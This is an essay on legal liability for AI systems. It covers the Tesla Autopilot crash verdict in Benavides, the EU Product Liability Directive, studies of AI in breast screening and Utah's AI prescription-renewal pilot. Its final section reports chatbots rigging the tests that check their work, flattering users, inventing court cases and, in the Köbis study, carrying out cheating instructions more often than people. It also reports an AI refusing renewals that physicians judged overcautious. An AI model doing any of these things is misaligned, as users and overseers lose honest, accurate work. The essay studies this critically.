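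California has written a similar idea into law. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or say that someone else was partly at fault.

Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. A business that lets an AI agent act on its behalf therefore generally can't show that a harm was unforeseeable just by saying it never imagined the particular mistake. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that agents have exceeded their instructions in several published incidents, so businesses that use them should expect harm of that kind. The argument is sound, but it gets weaker the more broadly the "kind" is defined. Blycha and colleagues also think courts will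 struggle to find the responsible party when agents from several companies interact, and they propose a registry of agents. The difficulty is real, but their remedy should be treated with caution because they designed the registry themselves.

Selbst concentrates on users, because most AI systems make a recommendation and leave the decision to a person. If a doctor follows a tool's bad advice, the question is usually whether the doctor was negligent, which is a matter for malpractice law. Selbst wants to keep it that way because, he warns, if all such cases became product claims, professionals could "disclaim their duties of care by buying a fancier computer".

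He also sees why negligence may fail here. People buy these tools to find patterns that people can't see, so a careful user often can't tell a brilliant recommendation from a mistaken one. Negligence law doesn't hold people liable for harm that more care could not have prevented. Suppose a firm's financial advisers, working unaided, make 100 costly mistakes a year, 60 of them careless. Sixty clients can recover their losses and 40 can't. With an AI tool, the advisers make only 50 mistakes, but 45 come from the tool and no careful adviser would have caught them. There are half as many victims, yet the number without compensation rises from 40 to 45. These clients are unlikely to recover from the toolmaker either, since product liability doesn't usually cover purely financial losses.

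In that example, the human baseline excuses the user because the machine is better than a human. Selbst doubts that courts can solve this alone, and thinks legislators would at least have to require tools whose reasoning users can inspect.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is more optimistic about existing law. Courts already handle uncertain causes in medicine, where nobody can be sure whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment, and he thinks they can do the same for AI with targeted changes. One change is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so that injured people would no longer have to propose an alternative design. But a manufacturing defect is a departure from a product's intended design, and there is rarely an agreed specification for training data. To show that the data were inadequate, an expert would probably have to describe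 better data and how the system would have performed with them, which brings back most of the argument about design.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further than Herbosch and argues that general legal principles are ready for AI as they stand. He says statutes written for one technology tend to date badly and to protect established companies. The hayrick and tug cases are good evidence that the general principles are ready, since both apply to software without much strain. But general principles don't help someone who can't obtain the evidence, and legislators can solve that problem with a fairly short disclosure rule.

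The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University. The project's principles won't bind any court, but judges often borrow from the institute's work.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In one Florida case, a jury judged the user and the maker together. George McGee was driving home in his Tesla Model S on 25 April 2019 with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides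 Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

McGee's driving is easy to judge by the human baseline. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph. Braking hard, at 0.8 g, he would have needed about 160 feet to stop, so an attentive driver would have had about nine seconds to notice the end of the road. Both sides accepted that such a driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

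The car's equipment had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car neither warned McGee nor braked. The plaintiffs did not have to show that a human would have done better than Autopilot, because their claim was about the car's design. Florida's standard instructions give jurors both design tests, and the two sides argued the case under both. The tests therefore compared the car with what an ordinary consumer would have expected in 2019 and with what Tesla could feasibly have built by then.

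The lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family criticised three features of the design, including the car's failure to brake for the Tahoe. The car had detected the Tahoe, which seems damning under a simple version of the capability standard. But Tesla (2025), in its motion to overturn the verdict, explained that the detection ran in "shadow mode", in which the software collected data for future features and had no connection to the brakes. Emergency braking systems in 2019 reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane. A system that also reacted to objects beside the road would have braked for threats that weren't there, and might have caused rear-end crashes. The company said that no car on sale could have prevented the crash at that speed with the driver's foot on the accelerator, and that the other side's own expert, Alan Moore, never firmly claimed that the emergency brakes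 should have engaged. Under a state-of-the-art rule, this is the weakest of the three complaints. A warning sound would have been less dangerous than unnecessary braking, although drivers learn to ignore frequent false warnings.

The evidence of a feasible alternative was better for the second feature, the lack of geofencing. Geofencing uses a car's location to disable a function on unsuitable roads. Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee was able to use it on a two-lane country road. Cadillac already restricted its system to suitable roads. Tesla replied that of more than 70 models with driver assistance, only the Cadillac had geofencing. It added that the Cadillac was a different sort of product because its drivers could take their hands off the wheel.

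Under Hand's reasoning in the tugboat case, one company's use of a device can be enough to show that it was available. It is harder to show that the device would have saved anyone. With Autopilot disabled, McGee could still have pressed the accelerator and dropped his phone. Missy Cummings, who testified against Tesla, thought that Autopilot had made him complacent, but she conceded that no specific study showed Tesla drivers using Autopilot reaching for dropped items more often than drivers without such a system.

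The third complaint, about how the car monitored its driver, is the strongest. Over three months the system had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention, and he had found that he could regain access by pulling over, shifting into park and driving on. Moore suggested that Tesla could have disabled Autosteer for a week after three lockouts. That would have needed no new sensors, and Tesla was already recording the lockouts. It also fits the reasoning behind section 12, since Tesla had information about this driver that the maker of an ordinary car would not have had. Tesla answered that McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, so even a strict check on his hands would have found nothing wrong. That is a good answer to a complaint about those 20 seconds, but it doesn't explain why he still had access after 23 lockouts.

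The argument about consumer expectations turned partly on Tesla's publicity. Elon Musk had said that the car's radar gave it "superhuman sensors", and a company commercial said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. McGee testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, but also that he knew it was his job to watch the road. There was no evidence that he had seen the commercial. Tesla argued that no ordinary consumer would expect a car to do what no car in existence could do. That would be a better argument if the company hadn't encouraged the expectation. (The two people who were hit had no expectations of the Model S at all. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the victims in earlier Autopilot cases had not been third parties.)

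A separate claim that the car had a manufacturing defect never reached the jury. The law firm WSHB, which writes from the defence side, says the judge dismissed it because there was no evidence that the car departed from its intended design. The car had behaved as Tesla intended, and the design claim was that this intended behaviour was itself defective.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. McGee had already settled a separate claim. The jury put the total harm at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The percentages divide responsibility between parties held to different standards, since McGee fell short of a careful driver and Tesla fell short of an expected or feasible car. They don't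 show which of the three complaints persuaded the jurors, or under which test.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of all three states asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, and no decision has been reported since.

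*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the business lobby's main objection. The jury faulted Tesla for lacking geofencing and a camera pointed at the driver only because it had supplied Autopilot. Nobody claims that every car needs these features. Tesla might therefore have been safer from lawsuits if it had left out driver assistance altogether, which is the same problem as with the omitted sensor.

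The objection works well against the braking complaint, where Tesla was trying out a detection system that most rivals may not have had. It works less well against the monitoring complaint. A system that steers for drivers can lead them to stop watching the road, and federal regulators found that Autopilot gave drivers too much confidence and did too little to hold their attention. Anyone who adds a feature that creates a new danger should expect to have to control that danger.

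Tesla has a stronger case on punitive damages. The Chamber's lawyers say that Florida courts don't usually punish a manufacturer whose product met industry standards, and they cite a state appeals court that rejected punitive damages in 2025 over another Autopilot crash. Custom reasonably counts for more here than in the tugboat case, which was about compensation, because punishment requires something much worse than being slow to adopt a precaution. The size of Florida's cap on punitive damages is also in dispute. The cap is three times the compensatory award, which comes to $387 million if the whole $129 million counts but about $128 million if only Tesla's share does.

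### The European Union's new directive

A European court would approach a similar crash differently under the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), if the car went on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectation test, but the word "entitled" makes it less dependent on what buyers believe. A court considers what the public at large, including the people standing beside the Tahoe, may reasonably demand.

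The directive settles an old argument by counting software as a product, whether it comes inside a car or by itself. It therefore covers AI systems, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A court judging a product's safety must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release, so a company can't defend a system that has learned something dangerous just by showing that it was safe when it was sold.

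The directive differs most from Florida's rule on timing. A Florida jury judges a 2019 car by what was known in 2019. Under the directive, if the maker keeps control of a product after the sale, for instance by sending it software updates, a court can consider the safety people were entitled to expect up to the time that control ends. The maker is also liable for a defect caused by the lack of an update needed for safety. It can still argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, but only if that was true throughout the period of control, and member states may remove this defence.

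If a car sold in 2027 crashes in 2030, its maker may have to explain why it hadn't installed a fix that was available in 2029. This capability standard rises as the technology improves. But the directive bars courts from finding a product defective merely because a better product, or a better version of the same one, has come out. The injured person has to show that the older version was less safe than people were entitled to expect, and a better new model is only one piece of evidence for that.

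The directive also helps people who can't explain how a system went wrong. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The maker can rebut either presumption. In a case like Benavides, the family might not need an expert to trace how Autopilot and the emergency brakes interacted. Cummings said that interaction was too opaque for her to tell which had failed.

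All of this applies to makers and other suppliers of the product, not to users who rely on it carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion measure, the AI Liability Directive. Kim explains that it would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Someone in Europe who loses money because an adviser trusted a bad recommendation must therefore still prove the adviser's negligence under national law, without the presumptions the directive would have provided.

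## Attributing errors in medical AI

Two radiologists read a 69-year-old Norwegian woman's screening mammogram without finding cancer, and doctors diagnosed it 623 days later. When researchers ran the original images through an AI system, it gave the images its highest risk score and marked the tumour's location. Four breast radiologists who knew where the cancer was then reviewed the images and still classed them as normal.

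Judged against what a typical human would have done, nobody failed the patient. The capability standard is stricter, because the images apparently held enough information for software to raise an alarm. But an alarm helps only if somebody acts on it, and whether they do depends on how many false alarms the software also raises.

### Sorting the missed cancers

Her case comes from Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* They reviewed 120 interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between a screening that missed them and the next one due. The AI had given all 120 its top score. The last column below applies the two standards to the reviewers' categories.

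| What the reviewers and the AI found in the earlier images | Cancers | Failure by |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious signs, and the AI marked the right place | 13 | Both standards |
| Subtle or vague signs, and the AI marked the right place | 43 | Capability, and sometimes the human baseline |
| Normal to the radiologists, but the AI marked the right place | 37 | Capability only, if anyone could have acted on the mark |
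| Subtle or vague signs, but the AI marked the wrong place | 8 | Usually neither |
| Normal to the radiologists, and the AI marked the wrong place | 19 | Neither |

Koch and colleagues also examined 24 cancers that radiologists had caught at screening but the AI had rated low-risk. The reviewers found five of these suspicious enough to count as misses by the AI. If the AI had been screening alone, those five would have been failures when judged against the human baseline.

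The subtle cancers are the hardest to judge because the reviewers had the later images in front of them, and a vague shadow looks much more like a tumour to someone who knows one grew there. A fairer test hides the outcome from the reviewers. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes an Italian review in which three experts read the old images of 130 interval cancers mixed with normal ones. At least two of the three would have recalled the woman for more tests in 22% of cases, only one would have in 24%, and none would have in 55%. The cases in the first group are fairly clear human failures. Those that only one expert would have recalled are much less clear, since competent radiologists evidently disagree about them.

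How often a missed cancer is attributed to reader error depends heavily on the method of review. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, cite a systematic review in which the share of interval cancers attributed to reader error ranged from 4% to 40%. In a lawsuit, the patient's lawyer and the hospital's lawyer could each find a respectable method that supports their case.

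It is also uncertain how many cancers only an algorithm can detect. Some tumours grow fast and may not have existed at the time of screening, so a mark in the right place could be a coincidence. A mammogram takes two views of each breast, and the AI marked the right place in both views for only 14 of the 68 correctly marked cancers with vague signs or none. Moshina and colleagues tested a newer version of the same AI on 46 interval cancers from tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional kind of mammogram. It correctly marked 16, but only one of those was in images that the radiologists considered normal. It also failed to correctly mark three of the eight cancers that the radiologists considered obvious. The numbers are small, but they suggest that much of what the AI finds is also visible to people, at least on better images.

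Suppose the mark on the Norwegian woman's images was a real detection. A radiologist who checked it would have seen normal tissue and probably ordered no further tests. To catch the cancer, the clinic would have needed a policy of sending every woman with a similar score for further tests based on the AI's result alone.

### "It could have caught this one"

Screening software typically gives each patient a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a warning. Sensitivity is the share of cancers the software catches, and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, because more healthy people score above it too.

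Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer, and recalls everyone the software flags. These figures are invented, but the software performs about as well as two Swedish radiologists at the higher threshold.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught | 60 | 72 |
| Cancers missed | 20 | 8 |
| Healthy women recalled | 149 | 595 |
| Share of recalled women who have cancer | 29% | 11% |

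If the clinic uses the higher threshold, 12 of the women whose cancers it misses can truthfully say the software could have caught their cancers. But the lower threshold would also have recalled another 446 healthy women, or about 37 for each extra cancer, and none of them will be in court to describe that harm. The eight women whose cancers both thresholds miss could make the same complaint about an even lower threshold, and a threshold of zero would catch every cancer by recalling all 10,000 women. No threshold a clinic chose would therefore meet the capability standard if it were applied to one patient at a time.

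Judging an AI against what it could have done works better when applied to the choice of threshold. The lower threshold is better if missing a cancer is worse than 37 false alarms. A false alarm usually means more imaging, sometimes a biopsy, and days or weeks of worry, while a missed cancer can be fatal, though a delay doesn't always change the outcome. Sensible people could choose different thresholds, but a company should be able to explain its choice. In Moshina and colleagues' study, the vendor's default settings hid the AI's marks on any examination scoring 7 or below out of 10, to limit false positives. Nineteen of the 46 interval cancers scored that low, including one that the radiologists considered obvious.

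Better software differs from a lower threshold. If a rival product caught 72 cancers while recalling only 149 healthy women, the first product's extra misses would be a real shortfall. Engineers compare products by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Changing the threshold moves a product along its curve, whereas improving the software raises the curve. An expert who says an AI "could have" caught a cancer should have to say whether they mean with a lower threshold or with better software.

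### AI against two radiologists

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could improve on ordinary mammography screening without causing more false alarms. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Half of the nearly 106,000 women in the trial were screened in the usual way, with two radiologists reading every mammogram. For the other half, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

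| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had higher sensitivity without a higher rate of false alarms, since specificity was the same in both groups. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, and screening found 29% more cancers.

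The result for interval cancers is less certain. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 12%, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the 18% upper limit narrowly meets that standard. Fewer of the AI group's interval cancers were invasive (75 against 89), which is encouraging, though Gommers and colleagues treat that comparison as descriptive only.

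The 29% figure is also easy to misread. The published sensitivities imply that screening caught about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If the 76 extra cancers would all otherwise have appeared within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had 11 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm. Finding them early may still save lives, but the trial has not yet shown how many.

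MASAI is good evidence for using AI alongside radiologists, but it can't show how the AI would do alone and offers little evidence about any particular missed cancer. Suppose a woman in the group without AI sued over a missed cancer. Even if the 12% reduction is real, AI would have prevented only about one in eight of that group's interval cancers, so she would need evidence from her own images. Such evidence may come from work that Kristina Lång, who led the trial, describes in Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Her team is running the AI on that group's mammograms and reviewing which interval cancers were visible in retrospect.

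A woman in the AI group whose tumour was missed might have a different complaint. If the AI rated her low-risk, only one radiologist read her mammogram, and a second might have seen the tumour. Her group did at least as well overall as the other group, but she lost the second reading that ordinary screening would have given her.

Hospitals that don't use AI may eventually be faulted too. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started to introduce it. If later screening rounds confirm the benefit, the case against hospitals that still don't use it will increasingly resemble the case against the tug owners who didn't supply radios.

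### When the AI becomes the doctor's standard

When a hospital uses AI, the AI's output can become evidence against the doctor. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested this in 2025 on 1,334 US adults acting as mock jurors. About half read about a patient with signs of a stroke. The radiologist missed a bleed on the brain scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. The rest read about a missed cancer. Each participant saw one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentages who sided with the patient.

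| What the participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who has seen an AI's flag has more reason to look hard at the scan, like the driver who knew about the ice on the bridge, so it is fair to blame them somewhat more for missing the bleed. But the flag doesn't change what is visible on the scan, so jurors would be wrong to treat it as proof that any competent radiologist would have seen the bleed.

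Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* quotes Bernstein's explanation that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that error rates correct this. That is probably right, but it is strange to find a 50% rate of false flags reassuring, since the other half of the flags are real. Suppose a radiologist spots nine in ten of the bleeds that the AI flags, and never sees a bleed that isn't there. Out of 100 flagged scans, 50 show bleeds, and she misses five of them. She therefore clears 55 scans, about 9% of which have a bleed. The treating doctor in this case was waiting to give t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make bleeding much worse, so a 9% risk would seem to justify at least a second opinion.

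The other error rate, the share of an AI's all-clears that are wrong, can also mislead jurors because it depends heavily on how rare the condition is. In the screening example, only 80 women in 10,000 had cancer, so a program that never flagged anybody would be wrong in only 0.8% of its all-clears. Jurors who hear that 1% of an AI's all-clears are wrong may mistakenly infer that a bleed it missed was unusually hard to see. To apply the human baseline, they need to know how often competent radiologists miss bleeds like this one, and they can't learn that from either of the AI's error rates.

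The same researchers published a follow-up in March 2026, using the brain-bleed case and 282 new participants. In both versions of the case, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist reported no bleed. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's flag already showing. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) found the radiologist at fault after one reading, and 74 of 140 (53%) after two.

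Before reading the case, participants learned the legal standard, which is a human baseline: radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. The verdict still shifted by 22 points depending on the order of work, although the patient suffered the same injury from the same wrong report in both versions. Two readings may look more careful than one, or the unaided reading may persuade people that the radiologist had an independent opinion. The experiment changed the number of readings and the presence of an unaided reading together, so it can't separate these explanations.

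Mock jurors who answer online, without hearing experts or arguing with each other, may not behave like real ones, but radiologists could still reasonably worry about the results. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have every incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and unnecessary tests. If radiologists stop overruling the AI, whoever sets its threshold in effect sets the standard of care. At the lower threshold in the screening example, 595 healthy women would have further tests partly because their radiologists feared being sued.

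### When no doctor looks

In *Liability Standards for Medical Robotics and AI* (2022), the law professor Frank Pasquale proposes strict liability when AI replaces a physician and a less stringent standard when it assists one. He thinks this would encourage technology that complements doctors' skills and would promote patient safety. One argument for strict liability is that a patient whose doctor has been replaced has lost the person most likely to notice the machine's mistake. Strict liability also spares her from having to prove what went wrong inside software she can't inspect.

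Abbott's complaint about driverless cars also applies here, since a safer machine could cost more to insure than a worse doctor. This matters more where doctors are scarce, because patients there may get no care at all if the machine is too expensive.

Strict liability is also harder to define in medicine than on the road, because an AI that misses a tumour didn't cause it in the way that a car causes a child's injuries by hitting her. To find that the AI caused harm, a court has to decide what it should have found, and so has to choose between the two standards again. That choice greatly affects the cost. If a company had to pay $200,000 for every interval cancer, at MASAI's rate of 1.55 per 1,000, it would need to collect $310 from each woman screened. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* classes 13% of 429 Swedish interval cancers as outright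 misses. Paying only for that share would cost about $40 a woman. Strict liability suits a wrong prescription better, since there the system has done something to the patient.

Replacing and assisting are also hard to separate. In MASAI, the AI assisted the first radiologist but often replaced the second. And if liability is lighter whenever a doctor is involved, companies have a reason to have one sign whatever the machine produces. Pasquale's rule therefore needs a test of whether the doctor actually contributes to the decision.

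Some companies have accepted responsibility before any rule required them to. Digital Diagnostics sells a test for diabetic eye disease that in 2018 became the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. The company has said it carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the test's errors. Patients therefore know whom to sue, but it is still unclear what counts as an error.

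### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone beyond diagnosis, letting a company called Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs in a pilot program. The system asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then either recommends renewal or refers the patient to a physician. Under the agreement, physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. They check afterwards for the next 1,000 patients, then review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

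Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the AI system, and leaves injured patients free to pursue any legal remedy. The state's licensing division agrees not to take action over the AI's prescription renewals. It also agrees not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The agreement doesn't specify whether the doctor would have to answer for the renewal in court.

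Utah and Doctronic both say the AI should be held to a human standard. The agreement measures it against "physician decision-making patterns". In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state medical board asked officials to suspend the pilot. Officials refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot's safeguards were designed to "replicate the standard of care". Company officials told Medical Economics (2026) that Doctronic's malpractice policy covers the AI itself and is meant to hold it to a standard comparable to a human clinician's. It is not known whether courts will agree. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked out whether the company takes on the doctor's responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked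 them to.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when physicians still checked everything. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. With a second reviewer's opinion included, at least one physician agreed with 97%. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it was overly cautious 31% of the time. Out of 1,000 requests, that is roughly 22 renewals that neither physician supported and 87 needless referrals. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent review.

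Agreement with doctors is a limited test, because doctors may be wrong or in a hurry. Doctronic's own proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient. Suppose the AI asks about side effects, the patient reports a new one, and the AI renews the drug anyway. A typical doctor might never have asked, so by that baseline the AI did no worse. It would still be at fault under the capability standard, because it had the patient's answer. A court might also find fault in a negligence case if it considered what the system knew.

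The company says it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, which raises the threshold problem again. Caution harmed some of the 87 patients, who went without a drug they needed while they waited for a physician. But adjusting the AI to agree with doctors more often could also remove checks that doctors skip only because they lack the time.

Utah is starting to let AI make riskier medical decisions. In October 2026, the state approved an AI from Nolla Health that will write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state's contract bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

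A month later, officials published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft divides clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts under an approved protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The company would be treated as a provider, with no immunity from malpractice claims. Since malpractice normally means falling below the standard of a competent professional, the draft seems to hold the company to a human baseline, whereas Pasquale would impose strict liability.

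The draft also provides the test needed to apply Pasquale's rule. Review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for that patient before the patient receives it, so a signature alone wouldn't be enough. By the draft's definitions, Doctronic's system would be assistive in the pilot's first phase, directive in the second and autonomous in the third. Under Pasquale's rule, the company would become strictly liable at some point during the pilot, even if the software never changed.

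## Judging misbehaviour by language models and agents

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, tell users what they want to hear, or rig the tests meant to check their work. Their defenders often reply that people do these things too. This appeal to the human-baseline standard can succeed only if people would do the same thing about as often in the same circumstances, and if we would excuse them for it.

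Inventing court cases fails the second condition. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers would have been in at least as much trouble if they had made up the cases themselves, so a developer can't excuse the model by pointing out that some people lie too. That defence works better for mistakes that people forgive in each other. A colleague who misremembers a date over lunch has done nothing wrong, and it is hard to be much angrier with a chatbot that makes the same mistake, unless it implied that it had looked the date up.

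### A fair comparison with people

Even for forgivable mistakes, a human benchmark requires measuring how often people make them, and it is easy to pick the wrong people. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, describes a study that put 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum to ChatGPT. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the answers from the forum's physicians. Those physicians were answering strangers online, probably in their spare time. The result is useful to someone choosing between Reddit and ChatGPT, but it shows little about how well doctors answer when they are paid to.

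The opposite mistake is to judge a machine against an inflated idea of human competence, as if people never made errors. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation".

A fair baseline gives people and the model the same task, time and tools. If it is used to judge misconduct, it also gives them the same incentives. A student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers will usually guess when unsure, and few people would call that lying. A fair comparison of a model's guessing with a person's therefore scores both the same way and lets both answer "I don't know".

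Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue for such care in comparisons between people and machine learning generally. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge, says developers should state how many people took the test, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checks three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard and finds that they included many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few. Those tests are about dangerous knowledge, but a developer who says that people flatter and cheat too should supply the same details.

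The 2025 paper *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, uses a game in which reporting a higher die roll earns more money. Players told either another person or a language model how to report the rolls for them. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the models were far more likely than the people to carry them out. Because the task and instructions were the same, "people do it too" is a poor defence of the models. A person may feel bad about lying for a stranger, and this difference is hard to remove from the comparison, but it is a reason to prefer human agents rather than to discount the result.

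In the other study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues compared eleven models with people responding to similar requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. Some of the human judgments came from a Reddit forum where anonymous strangers judge each other's disputes and have no reason to keep anyone happy. People who do have a reason, such as a hairdresser with customers, might flatter as much as the models did. The study therefore shows that models flatter more than disinterested people do, which is the right comparison for a user who wanted an honest opinion.

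### Performance and competence

An investigator who judges a car crash by the capability standard has to reconstruct the event, but anyone with access to a language model can give it the same request again. The answer may well differ, because models generate text partly at random, so one bad answer is weak evidence of what a model can do.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows, its competence, from what it does, its performance. Infants, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to know about gravity and merely lack control of their hands. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim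 sign language instead, and he still never learned its grammar.

Firestone asks how alike human and machine minds are, mostly in recognising images, and isn't concerned with blame. But hidden competence also matters to someone judging a failure, because although it didn't help the person harmed, it suggests that somebody could have got better behaviour out of the same model.

Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to perform as well as it can. The simplest method is to repeat the original request in a new conversation. This is better than replying "are you sure?", because models tend to abandon right answers as well as wrong ones when a user doubts them. An investigator can also collect many answers and see which is most common.

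If the failure was misconduct, the investigator can describe the act to the model in a fresh conversation and ask whether it was acceptable. Asking this suggests that something was wrong, so the investigator should also ask the same question about honest work. If the model condemns nine in ten cheats but also half of the honest solutions, its answers are weak evidence that it recognises misconduct.

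Finally, the investigator can give the same task to another model. If that model succeeds, its success proves only that some model can do the task, but it is good evidence that the task was feasible, as the Volvo's factory braking was in the Tempe crash.

### Sixty, eighty or ninety-five per cent

An investigator who samples many answers from a system can score them in several ways, and the verdict can depend on which score they choose. Suppose they ask a chatbot 100 tax questions, 20 times each.

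| Way of scoring | Questions right | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, on average | 60% | Nothing extra |
| The most common of 20 answers | 80% | Twenty times the computing |
| At least one of 20 answers | 95% | A way to tell which answer is right |

The 95% is usually the wrong figure to judge the chatbot against. Tossing a coin 20 times would almost certainly produce the right answer to any yes-or-no question about tax law at least once, without any knowledge of tax law. Someone also has to pick out the right answer, and a user who could do that wouldn't have needed to ask.

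The 60% measures the chatbot's performance. The 80% is the best measure of its capability, because anyone can find the most common answer without knowing the correct one. The exception is work that is easier to check than to do, such as a program that anyone can run or a proof that software can verify. If a system can reliably check its own attempts, it can discard the bad ones, and the 95% measures its capability.

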